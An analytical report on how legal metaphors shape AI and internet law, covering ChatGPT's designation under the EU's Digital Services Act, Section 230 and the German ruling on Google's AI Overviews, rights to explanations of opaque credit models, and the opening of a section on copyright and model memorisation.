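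Three years later the California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel addresses, and Intel also sued for trespass to chattels. Supporters of Intel urged the court to treat a company's servers like land. The comparison mattered because a landowner can exclude a trespasser who does no damage, while the owner of a movable object generally has to show harm to it, and Intel's computers had worked normally throughout. By four votes to three, the court refused, held that computers are personal property like telephones, and ruled for Hamidi.

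In *Place and Cyberspace* (2003), the law professor Mark Lemley criticised the idea of the internet as a place. He pointed out that nobody travels anywhere online, because one computer sends a request and another sends data back. He also argued that accepting the metaphor doesn't mean owners may exclude whomever they like, since the physical world includes streets, parks and shops open to the public. Judges had applied landowners' right to exclude people to the internet, but not the rules that keep some places open to the public. Lemley's second point is stronger, because it holds even if people keep talking about the internet as a place.

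For over a decade, according to the Institute for Law & AI's survey, the US military described cyberspace as a "domain" of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Armed forces organise themselves largely by domain, so the word suggested that cyberspace needed its own forces and commander. According to the survey, the metaphor helped expand the military's part in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command, and influenced how governments apply international law to cyber operations. A serious breach of military networks in 2008 had also pushed the Pentagon towards a single command. Still, if officials had thought of intrusions mainly as the result of badly made software, they might have looked first to the companies that made it.

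Congress took less than nine months to undo a judge's comparison of Prodigy to a newspaper. The comparison appeared in a written opinion, so its opponents knew exactly which ruling to overrule. The comparison of cyberspace to a place is harder to target because no single decision established it, and people who "visit" a "site" rarely notice that they are making a comparison.

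## Search engine or author: who answers for what a chatbot says

Section 230 assumes that one person writes a message and a company carries it. A chatbot's reply does not fit that assumption, because the company's own software writes it, often from material that other people published. People who stress the published material compare the chatbot to a search engine, an intermediary that carries or points to other people's content without writing its own. Those who stress the writing compare the company to an author, who is responsible for every sentence. In the EU, the search engine comparison has given OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, more duties. In the United States, it would tend to reduce a company's liability.

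### Listing, quoting and generating

A conventional search engine uses software to visit web pages and build an index of what they contain. Suppose a customer searches for "Miller's bakery hygiene inspection". The engine finds matching pages in its index, ranks them and lists links to them, usually with a line or two quoted from each. If a quoted line is false, the customer can see which website it came from, and the bakery knows whom to sue.

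A chatbot with access to the web begins in a similar way. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) explains that in ChatGPT, the language model decides whether a question calls for a search, and outside search providers help find the pages. The model then takes in text from those pages along with the question and writes an answer with links. Because it writes by predicting what text should come next, it may quote a page, paraphrase it faithfully, or combine several pages into a claim that appears in none of them. It might report that Miller's bakery failed an inspection when the page was about Müller's, a different bakery.

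If the model does not search, it writes from its parameters, the numbers its developers adjusted during training. Lorente and Gardhouse write that training compresses patterns from much of the internet into these numbers, so nobody can attribute the model's knowledge to specific sources. They cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT used its search function for 46% of queries, which means it answered more than half without retrieving a page.

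Lorente and Gardhouse think the difference between search engines and chatbots is smaller than it looks. Both answer questions on any subject, and they cite research suggesting that language models recall many facts by a process that resembles looking them up. This is a good argument about what people use chatbots for, but a weaker one about responsibility, because a search index can only return pages that exist, while a model can describe an inspection that never took place.

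### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine. According to *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, ChatGPT was the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules.

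Under the DSA, a search engine lets users search "in principle, all websites" and "returns results in any format". The second phrase helped the Commission, since a written paragraph is a format, like a list of links. EU legislators had also written in the preamble to the AI Act that a chatbot may serve as a search engine if it searches the web and combines the results into a single answer. Before the decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that ChatGPT "is like a search engine" because it can redirect people to a website. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok on X.

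The number of users was never in doubt. OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives a figure of 159.1 million by the time of the designation. OpenAI's help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

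OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists the risks OpenAI must assess and reduce, which include illegal content and harm to minors, users' physical and mental wellbeing, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also undergo an independent audit every year, set up a separate compliance department and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its global revenue for breaches.

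Child protection and elections, which few people would associate with the words "search engine", became prominent concerns because the DSA already attached them to large services of every kind. The same is true of media pluralism, the variety of news sources open to the public. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the designation, argues for the label partly because publishers are losing traffic. It cites a finding that people click through to sources 95.7% less often from chatbots than from traditional search. A publishers' trade group publicised the figure, so it may not be neutral, but OpenAI will now have to assess the problem. *Like Company v. Google* raises the separate question of whether chatbots' summaries also infringe publishers' copyright.

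OpenAI did not visibly oppose the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that since 2024 the company has treated ChatGPT in its transparency reports as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines. It was already publishing user numbers and running a form for reporting illegal content. After the designation, a spokesperson said the company was preparing to meet the additional requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando, by contrast, challenged their designations in court.

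In other settings, according to *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025), OpenAI insists that ChatGPT is a "super assistant" and not a search engine, while lobbying for access to the search indexes that sustain Google's dominance.

### Conversations without a search

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) uses an election to illustrate the difficulty. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, the DSA duties should apply. If the user then discusses whom to vote for, the duties may not apply, although that discussion could also contain misinformation.

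Vermeulen and Lemoine are less sure that the duties stop at retrieval. As far as they can tell, the decision does not separate ChatGPT's functions, and the DSA also requires a company to assess risks from "related systems", which might include the chat function. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking features, not its messaging. The regulatory news service MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether splitting them would leave gaps.

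Whether the duties cover more than retrieval matters most for the risks to minors and to wellbeing. Asking a chatbot for a polling date or a news story will often trigger a search, but confiding in it for hours may never do so. The parents who sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, complained of long, confiding conversations. If the duties cover only retrieval, the search engine label draws attention to these risks but leaves out many of the conversations in which they arise.

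Lorente and Gardhouse had proposed a broader classification, arguing that ChatGPT is also partly an online platform, like a social network or a marketplace, because users can build customised versions of it and publish them for others. They would have counted everyone who uses ChatGPT towards the threshold, because the software, not the user, decides when to search.

Stan sees a danger in calling a chatbot a platform. Platform law gives companies a "safe harbour", or protection from liability for what users upload, and the label would imply that a chatbot's output is somebody else's material. The danger is real but easy to overstate, because the DSA's protection for hosts covers information that users provide, and legal scholars cited by Lorente and Gardhouse have objected that the model, not the user, writes a chatbot's answers. Whichever label the Commission chose, a company would still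 have had to convince a court that the output came from users.

### Section 230 and text that software writes

American law has no counterpart to the DSA's list of duties for large search engines. When a search company is sued over content, the rule that matters most is Section 230's liability shield. So a company defending a chatbot's answer would benefit from comparing the chatbot to a search engine, though the same comparison added to OpenAI's duties in Europe.

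The Supreme Court came close to the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued because YouTube recommended Islamic State videos. At the hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI which generates poetry and polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and that its output is not protected. He offered this as an assumption before asking about recommendations, and the Court resolved the case without interpreting Section 230.

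Gorsuch took his verbs from Section 230, which protects providers of an "interactive computer service". Congress defined that term to include makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", so a company could argue that a summary is a digest and that Congress meant to protect it. But the definition only determines which companies may invoke Section 230. A company that qualifies must still show that someone else provided the information.

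Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that it does not protect a company when its AI tool creates the content in dispute. Judges need not follow the later opinions of a law's sponsors, but the text supports their reading, because anyone responsible "in part" for creating information counts as its provider.

Lawyers for online services often compare them to a pipe. They argue that a service should not be responsible for the users' posts it passes on, just as a pipe's owner is not responsible for the quality of the water the pipe carries. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, applies the comparison to generative AI and soon reaches its limit, the case where the pipe's owner adds water of its own. Crowell thinks a company has the best defence if its AI organises what users wrote without adding statements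 of its own. It advises companies to label AI output and keep records showing that the output derives from users' speech. The comparison puts the free flow of information first. It works better for software that sorts or removes posts than for a chatbot, which writes much of the content itself.

A federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, applied Section 230 to two similar cases on 24 March 2026 and reached opposite results. Both concerned Facebook advertisements for a fraud in which swindlers talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used AI to generate some of the false text and images. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the language, though inspired by the swindlers, was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms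 had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed that case because the swindlers alone had chosen the content.

On 11 June Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case too, under a federal statute that bars many state-law suits over false statements in securities sales. Their success in March had depended on treating the falsehoods as Meta's own statements, which also brought the suit within that statute. *Bouck* is therefore an early ruling on allegations that were never proved. Its reasoning about Section 230 may still persuade other judges, since the dismissal was on other grounds.

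In his blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, law professor Eric Goldman suggests reading the March ruling to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model writes, as opposed to text it repeats word for word.

In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, the summary that Google's software writes and places above its search results. According to the company, the summary said that the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices. The attorney general had in fact sued other firms, and Wolf River says that none of the pages linked to the summary named it as a defendant. If that is right, Google cannot attribute the false statement to another author. Even so, Crowell still described the protection of such summaries as an open question in August 2026.

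### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has decided a very similar dispute. Two related publishing companies in Munich found that when someone typed their business name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and accused them of dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions and changing names to avoid being traced. It cited a law firm's article that was about a different company and did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained by letter, email and online form, and Google asked for more information three weeks later.

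Under German law, someone who makes a false statement is directly responsible for such harm, while someone who only helps spread it, as a search engine does by listing a page, has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. Google argued that it belonged in the second group because the overview merely displayed other people's information automatically.

The Munich Regional Court I disagreed on 28 May 2026 and treated the overview as Google's own statement (LG München I 2026, case 26 O 869/26). It gave two main reasons. Google's software had summarised and evaluated the results in its own words and under its own headings, ending with advice on what to do. More importantly, the software had made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for the output because Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms.

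The Munich judges then asked why the law is lenient with search engines. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had explained in 2018 that people cannot use the internet sensibly without them, and that a search company cannot investigate pages whose authors it does not know. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because the ordinary list of links already makes the internet usable and Google can check an overview against the pages behind it. They had identified the principle behind the earlier rule, which Sunstein considers the hardest step in legal analogy.

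Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a newspaper publisher can be liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An overview is also complete in itself, and the court noted that it carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

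The publishers' last argument was that they would be left with nobody to sue. The linked websites had never made the accusations, and if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false statement that took some work to disprove. The court closed this gap by applying the ordinary law on false statements, so no new legislation was needed. It also found that the AI Act did not apply to the claim.

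The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal and that the vast majority of its overviews are accurate (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, places the ruling alongside decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says".

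That conclusion goes further than the judgment. The publishers obtained an order to stop, which does not require fault under German law, and they did not ask for damages. Because these publishers had complained, the judges also left open whether a company might have to check an overview only after someone complains. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle some of this.

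### New words and new falsehoods

The American and German rulings both distinguish passing on information from producing it, but a summary can do some of each. Every example in the table uses the same false statement, that Miller's bakery failed an inspection. The last two columns apply the reasoning of the rulings above to cases that the courts have mostly not yet decided.

| What the software did | Who introduced the falsehood | United States | Germany |
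|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted a false news page under a link | The news site | Section 230 protects the company | The company must act once it learns of an obvious violation |
| Paraphrased the false page accurately | The news site | Disputed | Disputed |
| Confused Miller's with Müller's | The company's software | Protection unlikely | The company is directly responsible, as in Munich |
| Invented the inspection without searching | The company's software | Protection unlikely | The company is probably directly responsible |

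The hard case is a chatbot's accurate paraphrase of a false accusation. On Goldman's reading of *Bouck*, the company loses its protection because the words are new. But under the test from the Roommates.com case, a service becomes responsible when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and a faithful paraphrase doesn't, because the false accusation was already in the source. The Munich judges' first reason, that Google's software used its own words and structure, would count against the company, but their more important reason, that the claims appeared in none of the sources, would not apply.

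In deciding liability, it makes more sense to ask who introduced the falsehood than whether the wording is new. A test of new wording would treat a careful summary like a made-up claim, and a company could avoid liability by quoting a libel at length when a short paraphrase would have served readers better. But the injured person may not be able to tell where the falsehood came from. When a model writes without searching, even the company may not know whether the model repeated something from its training data or made it up. It is then reasonable to expect a company that wants to be treated as an intermediary to name a source.

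### What comes with the label

EU legislators included large search engines in the DSA because of their influence on public life, so being classed as one brings duties under that law. Under Section 230, an American company benefits from showing that it only carries other people's speech. German judges did not require search engines to check pages, because they wanted to keep the internet usable, but they withdrew that leniency from a feature the internet can do without. The legal effect of calling ChatGPT a search engine therefore depends on which law applies.

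The law can also treat one company as a search engine for one purpose and an author for another. Google Search has the same DSA designation as ChatGPT, so Google must assess the risks that its service creates for elections and minors. That designation did not protect Google in Munich, where the judges refused to apply the DSA's protection for hosts because Google had done more than host content. Likewise, OpenAI's acceptance of the EU's search engine designation does not protect it from libel claims over what ChatGPT writes.

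American legislators could not simply copy the European duties along with the "search engine" label. Judges there have compared search engines to newspaper editors, as Judge Furman did in the Baidu case, and a company could use that comparison to argue that rules on how it presents election information interfere with its own speech. The US government already objects that the EU's enforcement against American technology firms infringes freedom of speech. But a company that claimed an editor's freedom for its chatbot's answers would find it harder to argue that the answers were someone else's and therefore protected by Section 230.

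## Black box: hidden workings and the right to an explanation

When a chatbot invents an accusation, even the company that runs it may be unable to explain why. People often call such a system a black box. Lawyers and scholars call the problem opacity, meaning that the people an output affects cannot see or understand the reasons for it. "Black box" is one of the 55 comparisons on Maas's list, but in its usual sense it doesn't bring a set of legal rules with it, because no body of law governs black boxes of that kind. People have used the metaphor to argue both that existing law already covers opaque AI and that AI needs new law.

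### Two kinds of black box

According to Harvard Design Magazine's *Black Box*, the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command used the term "black box" in the Second World War for primitive computers that guided night raids over Western Europe. The mathematician Norbert Wiener then gave it a general meaning in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. For Wiener, a black box was any system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs, including a human brain or a microprocessor. Kevin Hamilton adds in The Hedgehog Review that early programmers and psychologists borrowed ideas from each other, so the black box became a picture of both the computer and the mind at about the same time.

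The other black box is the flight recorder, which preserves evidence for use after accidents, whereas Wiener's box conceals its workings. David Warren, an Australian researcher whose father had died in an airliner crash, developed the recorder in 1954.

*The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale's book about finance and internet companies, uses "black box" to mean both a recording device, like the one on a plane, and a system whose workings are hidden. Companies record how fast people drive, what pills they take and which websites they visit, but those people cannot find out how the companies turn the records into credit scores, rankings and watch lists. Someone who objects to the recording will look to privacy law, while an objection to the secrecy will lead to calls for disclosure.

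Pasquale defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", and the word "remediable" matters for policy. Alan Greenspan, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had described modern markets as "unredeemably opaque". If they are, regulators can do little and deregulation looks sensible, but if firms keep their business obscure to avoid regulation, deregulation rewards them for it. In *Governance of AI* (2024), a House of Commons committee took a view of AI closer to Greenspan's view of markets, writing that the reasoning behind some systems' recommendations "may be strictly unknowable". Both descriptions can be true, because systems are opaque for different reasons.

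### Why a borrower cannot get an answer

Suppose a bank's software refuses a nurse a car loan and she wants to know why. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three forms of opacity, any of which could keep the nurse from finding out.

The software's maker may be keeping the formula secret. Pasquale describes several ways of doing this, from passwords and confidentiality agreements to answering an investigator's request with 30 million pages. The remedy is disclosure, either to the nurse or, if publication would help rivals or fraudsters, to a regulator or a judge. But Pasquale points out that financiers have responded to transparency rules by making their transactions more complex, and he thinks regulators should then limit the complexity itself.

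If the bank published everything but its model combined thousands of variables in ways its own engineers could not follow, the nurse would get a very long list of numbers. She would still need either research that shows how the model works or a bank that uses a simpler one. Developers of large language models have a similar problem, since they can read every parameter and still struggle to explain an answer. Pasquale's view that complexity mattered less than secrecy at technology companies therefore fits these models badly, though it was a fair judgement of search rankings in 2015.

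Finally, the model may be a short table of points that any credit analyst could read, but the nurse may not know that "utilisation" means the share of her card limit she has used. She needs an explanation in ordinary words, and neither a court order for the formula nor a research programme would give her one.

### Lenders already owe reasons

American credit law is the best example for the argument that existing duties are enough. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that denies someone credit to state its specific, principal reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) explains that those reasons must also describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

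In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, issued a circular applying this duty to what it called black-box models. A lender could not defend itself by arguing that its technology was too complicated, opaque or new. Rohit Chopra, the bureau's director, said an applicant's right to an explanation "is not diminished simply because a company uses a complex algorithm". If a model made it impossible to give accurate reasons for a decision, the lender could not lawfully use it for that decision.

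The black box metaphor usually works as an excuse, because nobody can blame a person for not seeing into a sealed box. The CFPB instead treated a lender's ignorance of its model's reasons as the violation. In effect, it banned unexplainable models in lending without any statute on AI, and put fair treatment of applicants ahead of lenders' gains in accuracy. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against relying on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms. If a model had marked an applicant down for where she shops, ticking the nearest item on the form would not tell her so.

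Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, also began from existing rules. She urged banks to be careful with machine learning in consumer credit, but called the guidelines on model risk "a good place to start", Risk.net reported in *Fed’s Brainard wary of black box AI models in consumer credit*.

The bureau, under new leadership, withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 guidance documents listed in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to the withdrawal notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the decision was "not necessarily final", but the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Andrew Liput's mortgage trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that the bureau issued a very similar circular, numbered 2026-03, in May 2026. Liput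 may have confused it with the original, which was numbered 2022-03.

Lenders' legal duty does not depend on the answer, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the reasons for a refusal. One change does make those reasons more important, because it removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. A rejected applicant who suspects a model of bias now has fewer ways to challenge it, and the letter explaining the refusal may be her main evidence. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to use the withdrawn documents in court. Even so, lenders can more easily neglect a duty that the regulator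 has stopped spelling out.

### New rights in Europe and Colorado

European legislators responded to opacity by creating rights. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people refuse, with some exceptions, to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

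The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what a company must tell someone about an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had found the customer's finances too weak. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. Showing how much the result would have changed with different personal data might be enough.

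Such an answer would help the nurse even if nobody understands the bank's model, because the bank can run it again with a higher income and see whether she passes. But several changes might reverse a refusal, and the bank could choose which one to mention. It might tell the nurse to earn more when paying off a credit card would have been enough. The Court also ruled that a company that pleads a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

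*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) notes that the European Commission's assessment for the EU's AI Act put opacity first among five "problem drivers" that justified one set of rules for all high-risk AI systems, a category that includes credit scoring. Article 13 of the Act requires makers of these systems to ensure that the companies using them can interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by a decision based on such output a right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision.

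According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028.

Colorado has created a comparable right in the United States. In May 2026, it replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one on automated decisions. The new law applies when a tool "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Companies must notify consumers beforehand and explain adverse outcomes within 30 days, and the state can seek up to $20,000 per violation (Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, 2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the law to loan servicing and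 debt collection and set out when a company may refuse a request for human review (PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

| Rule | Who receives what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The applicant gets specific, accurate reasons for a refusal | In force, but the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on algorithms |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person gets an intelligible account of how an automated decision used their data | In force |
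| GDPR, Article 22 | The person may object to a serious decision made only by machine, with exceptions | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The company using a high-risk system gets what it needs to interpret the output | Postponed with the other duties for high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person gets the system's role and the decision's main elements | Depends on the high-risk category, whose duties have not begun |
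| Colorado's 2026 law | The consumer gets notice and an explanation, and can ask for human review | Due on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it |

The two routes differ less than they seem to. In 2025 the European Court interpreted a right that had applied since 2018 rather than creating a new one. American credit law covers only credit decisions, so it gives no equivalent right to a job applicant rejected by a machine. That gap is a better argument for new legislation than any claim that AI is uniquely mysterious. Park would base the requirement on how a system is used, with explanations required for systems that allocate benefits or impose punishments. For generative AI, his priority is preventing infringement and misuse.

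### Keeping a record

The flight recorder suggests a different policy, logging what an AI system does. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, storing what its sensors detected and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators can work out how an accident happened.

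Similarly, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other provisions require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The logging requirement is one of the postponed duties.

A log can help an investigator even if nobody understands the model, though it does not explain the decision. If the bank has stored the nurse's data, the version of the model and the score, an investigator can check whether the data were wrong, or change one entry and run the model again. The resident who lost four months of housing support because of her city's chatbot would have needed only a transcript.

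Aviation law, however, requires airlines to fit flight recorders and has an independent investigator read them after a crash. Under the AI Act, companies keep the logs, and authorities have to ask for them. Without an independent investigator, a logging rule mostly gives companies better records of their own products.

Recording also raises a privacy problem that aviation hardly faces. A flight recorder records a crew at work, but a chatbot's log contains whatever its users confided. Pasquale's complaint about constant recording therefore applies to a measure meant to make AI accountable. Short retention periods and limits on access would reduce the conflict between accountability and privacy but not remove it.

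### The claim that researchers had opened the box

If AI is a black box, legislators have a reason to be cautious, which gives opponents of regulation a reason to deny that it is one. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, denied it in a letter to President Biden. The firm acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often refer to black boxes, but claimed that recent advances "have resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. It later repeated the passage in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on large language models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the claim and recounts what followed. The page comes from some of the firm's fiercest opponents, but it quotes the people involved.

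Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of AI models, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had told a US Senate forum the same thing, conceded under questioning that it was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, who signed the letter to Biden, said he had not proofread it and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he did not care much about the issue. According to the book's website, nobody is known to have corrected the record with either government.

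The claim also confused two causes of opacity: secrecy and the difficulty of understanding how a model works. Open-source developers end the secrecy by publishing their models' parameters. Andreessen Horowitz rightly said in its *written evidence on Large Language Models* that open models let academics experiment without commercial licences. But a researcher who downloads a model still has to work out what happens inside it.

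It is hard to tell whether the claim influenced the Lords, who could have reached their position without believing that anyone had solved the problem of opacity. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, their report called for a "nuanced approach" to open and closed models, with a review of the security implications and new rules that "support rather than stifle competition".

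### What interpretability research can show

The research the firm was referring to is called interpretability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that for decades the conventional wisdom was that models were inscrutable, and he credits the researcher Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand their inner workings.

A language model consists largely of neurons, small units that each turn many incoming numbers into one outgoing number. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would represent one concept, but many seemed not to. A common explanation was that models store concepts in combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs and far more larger combinations, too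 many for people to sort by hand, so researchers trained smaller AI systems to find the ones that represent concepts.

In late 2024, the research laboratory Transluce investigated why a small open model said, as many chatbots then did, that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. It had catalogued what tended to activate each of the model's neurons, and found that neurons associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September 2001 were unusually active during the comparison. In a calendar, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model answered correctly. The investigation succeeded, but explaining this one arithmetic error took months of specialist work.

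Sceptics doubt that the approach will ever do much more. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that none of the exciting findings from the past fifteen years has held up. A milder assessment by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, describes one family of methods as precise but impractical and another as practical but imprecise, and recommends using both as partial evidence. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to sceptics that fringe topics in AI have repeatedly become central, so judging the claims one at a time is wiser than dismissing the field.

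Judged that way, Transluce's demonstration gives some reason to doubt the MPs' suggestion that a system's reasoning may be unknowable in principle, since the researchers traced one error to its cause. It does not justify what Andreessen Horowitz told two governments. Even when researchers know what each part stands for, someone still has to trace how thousands of parts together produced one answer, then explain this in words a nurse or a judge can use.

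### Choices made outside the box

The black box metaphor directs attention to the mechanism, but people make many of the important decisions before the mechanism runs. At a bank, for example, they decide whether a credit model should predict missed payments or profit, which data it uses, and the score below which applicants fail. Managers could explain all of these choices without examining the model's inner workings. Pasquale makes the related charge that managers present disputable value judgements as science by putting them in mathematical form.

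Choosing an opaque model is itself one of those decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that opaque models are often unnecessary. American courts have used a proprietary program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Rudin compared it with a model of three short rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences, which was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. She also distrusts software that explains an opaque model afterwards by using a second, simpler model to imitate it. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, a bank could use it instead. If it sometimes disagrees, some applicants will receive false reasons, which is a serious problem for any lender that has to describe the factors it "actually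 considered".

Rudin's case for interpretable models is convincing for loans and bail, where the data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts. It does not extend to chatbots, because nobody has written a short list of rules that would let a computer hold a conversation. Legislators could therefore require interpretable models for loan and bail decisions, but would have to rely on testing and logs for chatbots.

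Defenders of opaque models also reply that people are black boxes, as Wiener's use of the term implied. A loan officer cannot inspect her own neurons. The law requires only that she give reasons, which can be compared with the file. The comparison between people and models is partly fair, but a bank can question a loan officer, and she decides a few cases a day, whereas one model may apply the same mistake to every applicant in the country.

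A readable model can still have unjust rules. One of Rudin's rules predicts that a man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested again, whatever his record. Because the rule is written in a single line, his lawyer can object to it.

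## Student or copying machine: training AI on copyrighted work

Novelists, illustrators and songwriters want to know whether AI models contain their work. AI firms usually reply that a model learned from the work, as a student learns from books, while many authors and artists compare the model to a copying machine. The law treats learning and copying differently. Anyone may read a novel and then write in its style, but copying the novel requires the copyright owner's permission or a legal exception. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright.

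### What a model keeps of a book

Training starts with ordinary copying. Engineers collect texts and split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters a little to make the correct tokens more probable. The developer can then delete the texts and keep the parameters, which are a table of numbers. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* explains that nobody can open this table and read a song in it.

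Most texts change a model's parameters too little for the model to reproduce them, but some, often those that occur many times in the training data, change them enough that it can. Researchers say the model has memorised these texts, and they call getting them back out extraction. A short match does not prove memorisation, because a chatbot may produce a common phrase by chance or repeat words from the user's prompt. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum match as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, reproduced almost exactly.

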